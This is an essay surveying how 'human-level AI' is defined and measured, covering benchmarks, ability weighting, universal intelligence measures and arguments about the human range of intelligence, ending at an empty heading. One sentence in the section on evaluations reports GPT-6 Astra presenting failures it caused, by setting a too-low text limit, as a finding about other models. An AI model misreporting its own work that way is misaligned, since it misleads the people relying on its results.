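# Human-level AI as a point on the scale of intelligence, and why it is hard to hit

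## What "human-level AI" means and why it may be hard to hit

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that performs about as well as people do. People who use the phrase usually picture intelligence as a ladder, with humans on one rung and machines climbing from below to reach that rung and perhaps pass it. Forecasters rely on this picture when they give a year for human-level AI, as does anyone who expects a period when machines will be roughly people's equals.

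These machines are now mostly language models, programs that produce text, and increasingly operate computers, by predicting what comes next in a sequence. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, at first so that it gets better at predicting huge amounts of human writing, and later so that its answers and actions earn higher marks. Researchers test what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. Some benchmarks have a human baseline, the score that a stated group of people gets under stated conditions.

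OpenAI's Astra models are hard to place on the scale of intelligence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of research-level mathematics problems, most of which would defeat most professional mathematicians. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still makes mistakes on tasks that an office worker does without thinking. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them in a picture, or naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers the variants correctly every time it is tested. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4 percent, as Faisal reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's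 First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026), which means it made at least one mistake in about one family in thirteen. The questions are easy, but they aren't a fair sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the families around ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a similar gap in ordinary use, where the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

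The term "human-level" does not specify which people to compare an AI with, which tasks to use, what conditions to test under, or how to combine the results. More testing would therefore not settle whether GPT-6.2 Astra is human-level.

### Four things the phrase leaves open

"Human" may mean an average adult, a trained professional, the best person alive at a task, or a whole team. The companies trying to build human-level AI do not specify which they mean. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three of their definitions. OpenAI's goal is systems that outperform "humans" at most economically valuable work, Google DeepMind's is AI at least as capable as "humans" at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, writes of matching human performance at all tasks. Each wording could refer to the best person, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody.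 A chess program that beats nine adults out of ten but loses to every grandmaster is human-level if the standard is a typical adult, but not if it is the best player. Some people do choose a standard. EA Forum's reference entry *Artificial intelligence* uses the average or typical person. Elon Musk used the best individual when he predicted in 2024 that AI would soon be smarter than any one human. That same week, Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, insisted that human-level AI was still far away. Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* reported both forecasts and observed that nobody had agreed on the standard.

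The choice of tasks affects the answer at least as much. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark based on the everyday work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. They found that the best models of the time came close to the experts. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say they think it is a mistake to sample the economy that way. They kept eleven fields in which they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design, quantitative trading and law, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model they tested scores 12 percent. That alone does not put the model below people, since a good chip designer would presumably do badly at quantitative trading. But it does show that any claim about AI "nearing experts" depends on which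 tasks were chosen. The tasks can also change as models improve. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, and it dropped a basic charting task once a model could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If a benchmark drops tasks once models can do them, it will keep showing AI below the human standard for as long as any tasks remain.

Whether a machine counts as human-level also depends on how much time and money it gets, and what tools. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, asks whether a program that does everything a person does, but costs ten billion dollars a year to run, is human-level. Either answer can be useful, depending on the purpose. Cost hardly matters to how governments would react to such a machine, or to whether it would take resources by illicit means, but it is the main consideration in whether the machine would replace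 workers. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, adds that the expensive version could come years before the affordable one, and that people often imagine the two arriving together merely because they use the same term for both.

The same model can also score very differently under different test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent, for $26,000 of computing, on a partly secret set of games and with a standard set-up that lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. OpenAI's announcement reports 99.9 percent for the same model on ARC-AGI-3. The 37-point difference must come from how the testers ran the model and which games they used. A percentage alone also leaves out how long the work took. On OSWorld 2.0, a test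 of office-type computer work, OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes a task, against 65.7 percent for an earlier model at roughly 75 minutes. Whether 40 minutes is good depends on how long a clerk would need.

Finally, an overall score depends on how its parts are weighted. Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one index, which Lee breaks down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trails on software engineering, by 164 to 167, so giving software enough weight would reverse the order. Averages also hide failures. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on the staff's tasks by the standards they apply to employees. The same two models each met 65 percent of the requirements, but every task would still have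 gone back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about those models.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes these choices into a formula. Let $\mu$ be a distribution over tasks, $B$ a budget of computing, time and tools, and $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ the performance of agent $A$ on task $\tau$ within that budget. One way to sum up the agent is its average:

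$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

Another is the level that it reaches on all but a small fraction $\delta$ of tasks:

$$G_{\mu,\delta}(A;B) = \sup\{\theta : \Pr_{\tau \sim \mu}(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta) \ge 1 - \delta\}$$

Suppose a machine scores 0.99 on nine of ten equally common tasks and 0.20 on the tenth, while a person scores 0.80 on all ten. The machine has the higher average, 0.91 to 0.80. With $\delta$ at 5 percent, the tenth task counts in full, so the person scores higher, 0.80 to 0.20. An employer will care about the average if somebody else can do the tenth task, and about the lowest score if not.

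Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison, not a definition, because the formula has no entry for "a human" until someone picks one. This is fair when the phrase is used alone, but too harsh once someone specifies the human, the tasks, and the limits on time and money. For example, anyone can check the claim that a system is "as good as the median tax accountant at this list of returns, in a day, for under $500."

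### As good at everything, or as good on balance

Most writers who don't specify what they mean by "human-level AI" use it in one of two senses. In the strict sense, a human-level AI is at least as good as people at every task. In the aggregate sense, it is as good as people on balance, with strengths that make up for its weaknesses.

Grace points out that if a machine's skills develop at different rates, many of them will have passed human level long before the last one catches up. Computers overtook everyone at arithmetic decades before they could hold a conversation. The first machine to meet the strict standard would therefore be enormously superhuman for most purposes, and "human-level" would be a misleading name for it. A machine could also miss the standard for reasons that hardly matter. AI Impacts imagines an AI that cannot fully compete for the job of waiter because a few diners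 prefer a human. *Taboo human level intelligence* adds that if the term means being the best at everything, no human has human-level intelligence.

The aggregate sense avoids these problems, but it requires deciding how much weight to give each ability, such as how much skill at mathematics makes up for an inability to count mugs. The EA Forum entry concedes that it is unclear how to make such trade-offs or what could justify them. Money is an obvious candidate for a common measure but a poor one, because, as AI Impacts notes, companies will pay more for some machines than for a worker. A microscope may be worth more than a technician's salary without being the technician's intellectual equal.

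Two evaluations of Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026 show how much the verdict can depend on the standard used. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and answered "almost". The model had planned a business that would have impressed him from a team of his MBA students. It had also made an accurate but joyless website about poetry, and didn't notice anything was wrong until he complained. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard for employees. Both evaluations can be right, because a model can match "most experts at most tasks" despite some weaknesses, while a standard that requires work to be usable as it stands allows far fewer.

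### Why human-level AI and AGI are different things

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks. Many definitions use human ability as the standard, and many writers treat "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in practically all cognitive domains.

Some writers advise against using "human-level AI" as a synonym for AGI, chiefly because a system's level of ability doesn't determine its breadth. A calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic but useless for everything else. Fletcher and Khan make the same point about Google's search engine, which has recalled more facts than any person for at least a decade without anyone calling it AGI. A machine might also be able to attempt any task but do almost all of them worse than a typical adult. Nature offers no clear example of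 this, since humans are the only species with this sort of generality, and that may be why people so easily conflate level and breadth. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, reviews nine prominent definitions and grades systems separately on performance and generality. Other definitions don't refer to humans at all. One that Fletcher and Khan discuss, by the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Another, from leaked documents about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, set the threshold at $100 billion in profits.

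The term "human-level" also causes a more practical problem. It suggests a human-like balance of abilities, so a conversation about powerful AI tends to stall when somebody correctly objects that no AI will have that balance. *Taboo human level intelligence* proposes dropping the term because an AI could be dangerous without being a great composer or art historian, and looking for things it still cannot do may distract from what it can. The term is still useful if the comparison is made explicit, since people's jobs and safety are at stake and they will want to know how a machine compares with them.

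### Three claims about a hard target

People who call human level a hard target may mean any of three things.

The narrow-range claim is that people occupy a small part of the scale of intelligence, so AI will cross it quickly. A well-known drawing illustrates this by putting the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same spot on a long line. If the claim is true, we should expect any period of human-like AI to be brief. AI would soon pass from below the human range to above it, leaving people little time to learn from systems at their own level.

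According to the mismatch claim, AI's abilities differ so much from people's that AI never equals a person in every ability at once. If so, the expected period of human-level AI never comes, however fast or slow progress is. Instead, machines would be far better than people at some things and worse at others, possibly for many years. Someone who waited for human-like AI before acting would wait until the last weakness had gone, and by then the machine would be far ahead at nearly everything else.

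The no-stop claim is that nothing about human level would make AI progress halt there. If the claim is true, a period of human-like AI might well arrive, and might even be long, but nobody could count on it to last. If the claim is false, human-like AI could be the normal condition for generations.

None of the three claims follows from the others. Human intelligence might span a huge range that AI takes decades to cross, and AI might still go on to surpass the most intelligent people. Or people might occupy a tiny part of the scale, while a treaty or technical obstacle keeps AI within it. The mismatch claim could be true whether progress is fast, slow or has stopped. Unlike the narrow-range claim, it doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

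## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

Placing all minds on a ladder requires that, for any two people, animals or machines, either one ranks higher or they rank equally. The ranking must also be consistent, meaning that if A ranks above B, and B above C, then A ranks above C. People's heights can be ranked this way. Mathematicians call such a ranking a total order, or a weak order if different things can tie. A partial order is equally consistent but can leave some pairs unranked.

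Comparing minds ability by ability gives a partial order. A mind's ability profile is its level on each ability, and one profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. A profile of 8, 8, 8 dominates one of 6, 5, 7, regardless of which abilities matter most. But in many pairs, each mind is better at something, and dominance doesn't rank those pairs.

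### How weights decide the order

Suppose an AI scores 9, 9 and 2 on three abilities, and a person scores 6, 5 and 7. Neither scores higher on all three. If the abilities count equally, the AI leads by 20 to 18. If the third counts double, the person leads by 25 to 22. The two tie when the third ability counts 1.4 times as much as each of the others, and the scores don't determine whether its weight should be above or below that. Even the choice of units can act as a weight. A tester who marks the third ability out of 20 and the other two out of 10 has doubled its weight, perhaps without noticing.

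If we rank one system above another whenever it is better at most abilities, ignoring by how much, the ranking can go in a circle. Suppose A scores 3, 1 and 2 on three abilities, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 1, 2 and 3. A beats B on the first and third abilities, B beats C on the first and second, and C beats A on the second and third.

Other methods that use only the order also have limits. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, the philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden study words such as "healthy" and "athletic", which depend on several things at once. They apply a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about combining people's preferences, with abilities in place of people. Suppose we know only how three or more systems rank on each ability. Then no method can always produce a complete and consistent overall ranking while meeting four modest conditions. The method must work for every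 possible set of profiles. It must rank A above B whenever A is better at everything. Its ranking of A and B must not depend on how a third system did. And no single ability may settle every comparison on its own.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden still think "healthier" is meaningful, since people use the word successfully all the time. They see two promising solutions. One is to accept an overall ranking that is incomplete or sometimes circular. The other is to use more information than the order of the systems on each ability, such as how far apart they are, which raises the question of weights again. There will usually be several reasonable ways to combine the abilities. On their account, "A is healthier than B" is definitely true if all the reasonable ways agree on it, and neither definitely true nor definitely false if they disagree. In the example above, the AI is definitely ahead if nobody could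 reasonably count the third ability more than 1.2 times as much as the others. If any weight from one to two is reasonable, there is no fact about which is ahead overall.

### Why one number works within a group

Psychologists nevertheless sum up a person's intelligence in one number, the IQ, and it works fairly well. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, from reaction time to general knowledge. Statisticians extract a general factor, or *g*, from these correlations. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes, IQ is a reasonable predictor of school results, job performance and even the risk of dying in an accident, which is lower for people with higher IQs.

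When test scores correlate, the choice of weights matters much less. Suppose the scores on any two of ten tests correlate at 0.5. The total for the first five tests then correlates at 0.83 with the total for the last five, although the totals have no test in common. If the tests were unrelated, the totals would be too. People still have particular talents, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a popular view that puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy with more specialised abilities below it. But extreme mixtures of ability are rare. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's example is someone with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning.

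Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3, looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. That sum explained about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight. A second, much smaller pattern separated models that are good at working through tasks on a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. The five models at the top of this second pattern were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the typical correlation between the rankings on two benchmarks was 0.73, and it was only a little lower for benchmarks from different subjects (0.68) than for those from the same subject (0.79). Some of this agreement arises because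 models have improved over time. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover many years will tend to agree with each other.

Epoch offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. If that explanation is right, the factor partly reflects how companies spend their money, and a company with different priorities could build a model that doesn't fit the pattern.

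On either explanation, a number that works among people and a number that works among models don't add up to one that works for both. Add a weaker AI and a weaker person to the earlier example, each one point lower on every ability than the stronger member of its group:

| | Abilities | Equal weights | Third counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI | 9, 9, 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Weaker AI | 8, 8, 1 | 17 | 18 |
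| Stronger person | 6, 5, 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Weaker person | 5, 4, 6 | 15 | 21 |

The stronger AI outranks the weaker AI, and the stronger person the weaker person, however the abilities are weighted. Within each group, the three abilities are perfectly correlated. But equal weights put the stronger AI first and the weaker person last, while doubling the third ability's weight puts the stronger person first and the weaker AI last.

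The same problem arises when a language model takes an IQ test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that models already score above the human average, and that this doesn't establish that they are human-level. IQ puzzles are informative about a person because people who are good at them tend to have other skills too. We can't assume this is true of a machine, which is also a reason to be careful with indices that place people and models on one scale.

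### A measure that includes every computable task

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing the tasks by including all of them. In their definition, which ties intelligence to success across many environments, an environment is anything an agent can interact with step by step: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A game of chess is an environment, and so is guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Their measure is

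$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent is $\pi$, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. For each environment $\mu$, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.

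The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. An agent that follows this principle will tend to do well on their measure.

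This gives every agent a single score, and some of the rankings look sensible. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it is useless in every environment except chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked so far scores higher than either. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest score. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank, but they suspect that people might not be far above some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

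Nobody can compute the measure exactly. Finding $K(\mu)$ requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those keep running, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop with the right answer. The measure can still serve as a definition, which is how Legg and Hutter present it, rather than as a test. They suggest approximating it by trying an agent on a large sample of environments.

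The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory, on the idealised computer that runs it. In a language with chess built in, chess would be a very simple environment. Switching to another machine changes every environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But a change of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple.

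Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be, using a closely related version of the measure. For any behaviour that a program can produce, even doing nothing, some reference machine makes that behaviour score as close to the maximum as you like. This machine gives most of the weight to an environment that acts normally while the agent sticks to the chosen behaviour, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A similar trick makes AIXI, which is supposed to be the most intelligent agent possible, score almost zero. Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and most people would agree. But nobody has defined which machines are natural, so the measure still depends on a human choice.

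Leike and Hutter show that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse. We can therefore rank agents only by leaving some tasks out or by giving some more weight than others.

Legg and Hutter's weights also favour tasks that few people would consider the most important. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. Complex tasks such as running a hospital or bringing up a child would presumably count for very little.

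### The case against a linear scale

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, a popular attack on the idea of a ladder of intelligence, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Zoologists have no such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it has hidden several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but some of its other mental abilities are far weaker than ours. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. That goes too far, because a machine that was better than people at everything would be smarter than people however we weighted the different abilities, and we wouldn't need a scale to see it. Kelly also argued that no such machine will exist because engineers will always have to trade one ability against another, but that is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from the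 lack of a scale.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully against the linear model, on which we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Anyone who predicts that AI's intelligence will grow exponentially relies on this model, because the prediction needs a single quantity to measure. They suggest trying to build such a scale by dividing thinking into types of task, weighting each type, scoring a system on each, and combining the scores, perhaps with a penalty for failing badly at something important. This might give the system an intelligence of 3.56 on "Model X", but there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

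Scientists might be able to discover the right weights if general intelligence were a single real thing behind all the separate skills, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that it is. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, yet there is no clear reason to think it is part of the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would ignore a large part of what human minds do, but including it requires deciding how much it counts.

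They instead treat intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, with as many dimensions as there are kinds of goals and environments. They call an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles ours and "strange" if it doesn't, and they expect AI to stay strange, combining superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. We can therefore learn little about a system's overall ability from one absurd error. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Similarly, when GPT-6.2 Astra miscounts steaming mugs, we learn only that it has a blind spot. By the same reasoning, an excellent score on one type of test doesn't show that a system is good at much else.

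Model X and Model Y will rank two minds differently when each mind is ahead on some abilities, as is the case with people and current AI, but they will give the same ranking when one system is ahead on nearly everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars have much narrower abilities than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their argument therefore rules out a complete ranking of minds but allows a partial one.

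### Whether people are general either

The ladder also places the human level at the point where intelligence becomes general. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that human intelligence is not general. He imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI which can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and defends it by saying that most people can't either. On his definition, an agent is general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and people fail this test. Existing programs can recover a password from the sound of typing, or estimate from a picture of the back of the eye whether someone smokes, and Yampolskiy thinks no unaided person could learn to do either.

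He also quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut a child's fibres at birth and reconnected them in a scrambled but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. A program that didn't rely on this would lose nothing from the scrambling. Human vision seems general to us only because we never encounter scrambled input.

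LeCun returned to the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but is poor at chess compared with a program that runs on an ordinary computer and isn't especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

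Both sides can be right, since they mean different things by "general". But the objection by Hassabis and Musk doesn't show that minds can be ranked on one scale. With unlimited time and paper, a clerk could do by hand any calculation that a supercomputer can, so by that standard the two would be equal. To rank minds we have to set limits on time and memory, and within those limits people are specialists.

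This also affects the general factor, *g*. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who observes that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, since there would be no point in setting the others. So *g* summarises performance on a selection of tasks that suits us. Yampolskiy suggests that if we averaged over all possible problems, AI may already be smarter than any human. This is hard to defend because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which Chollet also cites. According to the theorem, all problem-solving methods do equally well when we average evenly over every possible problem, so Carlsen, a chess program and a random guesser would be equals. Yampolskiy argues that an AI could escape the theorem by choosing among many methods, but the theorem also applies to any method of choosing.

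### Chimpanzees, lamp posts and large machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among those most worried about superintelligence, concede that intelligence isn't one quantity. But they don't think this makes much difference, as they explain in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, yet there is still a clear gap between chimpanzees and humans, who have gone to the moon. They argue that a machine could have odd limitations, as people do, and still leave us as far behind as we have left the chimpanzees.

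This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the lack of a single scale that AI can't greatly surpass us. It changes the subject slightly, from how intelligent a mind is to what it can bring about. It also compares a chimpanzee with a whole civilisation, since reaching the moon took thousands of people and centuries of written knowledge. But for judging danger, what a mind can bring about is probably the right thing to compare.

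Another reply is a parody dated 1 April, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, in which Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) pretend to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of their seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or even the logarithm of girth times the square of height, and any future machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. In a footnote, they allow that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". The newsletter AGI Friday, in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, uses the parody to make the serious point that a cargo ship is larger than a person even though "large" is vague and nobody has agreed on a formula for it.

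The comparison works for the ship because the ship is larger on every measure. It works less well for a long, thin snake, which may be longer than a person but weigh much less. Today's AI is more like the snake, ahead of people on some measures and behind on others. So the parody shows that a machine could be clearly more intelligent than people, but not that we could tell when it had matched them.

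AGI Friday compares reaching AGI to a growing child becoming smarter than a chimpanzee. There may be no exact day when this happens, but at some point it has. The newsletter proposes to call a system AGI once nobody can find a way in which it is less capable than people. It admits that chimpanzees may still be smarter than humans in very specific ways, which stopped mattering long ago. If so, its definition is stricter than it needs to be, because a machine could likewise become far more powerful than us while some weakness remains. A reader of the newsletter expects that AI, however skilled it becomes, will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and really are bad for it.

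### Which comparisons survive

We can still compare minds on one well-defined task, as with Carlsen and a chess program. We can also say that one mind is ahead of another overall if it is at least as good on every ability in a stated list and better on some, or if every reasonable way of weighting the list puts it ahead. A recent language model is usually ahead of one from several years earlier in this sense, and an adult human is ahead of a chimpanzee on almost any list that people would draw up. We can also choose the weights to suit a purpose. A law firm that needs someone to check contracts can compare an AI with a trainee, because it knows how much a missed clause costs and can ignore abilities the job doesn't require. But we can't rank GPT-6.2 Astra and a typical office worker on intelligence in general, because each is better at some things and reasonable people would weight those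 things differently.

Distances are harder to justify than order. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call the first student 50 percent better. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* applies this to Epoch's index, which estimates each model's capability from the equation

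$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of the model, $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model that scores 88 percent is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27 percent is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. But this gap depends on the choice of curve, and other curves can fit the scores just as well. The method also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that without this assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, not the gaps between them.

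The numbers on the index are also a convention. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to put the values in a convenient range, and may change them. Such an index can't show that one model is twice as intelligent as another, or halfway to human level. A ranking alone also can't support the drawing that puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same spot, because a ranking gives their order but not the distance between them.

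## Whether human intelligence spans a narrow range

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a scale of intelligence that puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point. He used the drawing in lectures and explained it in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that we deal only with other people in everyday life, so our scale of intelligence runs from the village idiot to Einstein. His own scale adds a mouse and a chimpanzee. All four are near the left end, and the line continues to the right with no one else marked on it.

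Yudkowsky bases his argument on how brains are built. Einstein and the village idiot have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's genetic advantages may amount to "engine tweaks". The difference between either of them and a chimpanzee is much greater. Yudkowsky thought that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two people apart, and that our descendants may not see much difference either.

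The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He thought the right of the line was for minds such as a brain the size of Jupiter, though he admitted that the idea came from science fiction, which isn't evidence. The two men may have disagreed less than it seemed, if Hofstadter was comparing Einstein with minds that exist and Yudkowsky was comparing him with every mind that could exist. Since the line has no units, neither could show that the other had put Einstein in the wrong place.

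In a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how AI might move along the scale of intelligence over time. It starts at zero, and many years of hard work take it to the level of a mouse, many more to that of a chimpanzee, and many more to that of the village idiot. A few moments later, it is beyond Ed Witten, one of the world's leading physicists. "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," Bostrom said, and will probably "swoosh right by". The image combines the claim that AI won't stop at human level with the claim that the human range is narrow. But if the range is wide, AI could take a long time to cross it even without stopping.

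### Room above people, and speed past them

The drawing could mean that there is vast room for minds above Einstein, or that AI will go from weak to brilliant quickly. Yudkowsky's essay mostly defends the first claim. He points out that a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, even with trillions of connections between brain cells. He also calculates that if an important insight takes no more than five minutes, someone awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month. The multiplication example is good evidence that brains are inefficient at some kinds of thinking. The figure for insights is less convincing, because an insight often depends on an earlier one or on the result of an experiment.

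AI may cross the human range slowly even if there is vast room above Einstein. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If the laws of physics allow a machine to score a million, people occupy only 150 of those million points. But an AI that starts at zero and gains four points a year would spend 12.5 years below the human range and 37.5 years inside it.

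How much room there is above people depends on how the human range compares with the space above it. To estimate how fast AI would cross the human range, we need to compare that range with the space below it, which AI has already crossed in a roughly known time. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares the human range only with the space below, and concludes that the range is large.

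### The argument for a fast crossing

The argument that AI will cross the human range quickly has three premises: human brains are nearly identical in design, a smaller difference between two designs takes less engineering to cross, and a step that takes less engineering happens sooner. So once AI reaches the village idiot's level, it should reach Einstein's soon afterwards. Alexander, who at first found this very convincing, gives the example of an AI that reaches a mouse's level in 2020 and a chimpanzee's in 2030, and then might reach an average person's on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

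Human brains are certainly more similar to each other than to those of other species, but this may not be enough to show that human intelligence spans a narrow range. In his talk, Bostrom compares Witten with Kanzi, an ape who learned to use 200 symbols, and describes their brains as "basically the same thing". He thinks the 250,000 generations since their last common ancestor are too few for complicated new mechanisms to evolve. He concludes that "relatively minor changes" in the brain took us from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles.

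If minor changes in design take little engineering, AI should also get from chimpanzee to village idiot quickly, but Bostrom expects that step to take years of "really, really hard work". If minor changes can take years, the step from the village idiot to Witten might too. Two people differ far less than a person and an ape, as Bostrom could reply, but this doesn't show that the step would take only "a few moments", because nobody knows how many years of work a given difference in design represents.

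### Rocket cars and dead brains

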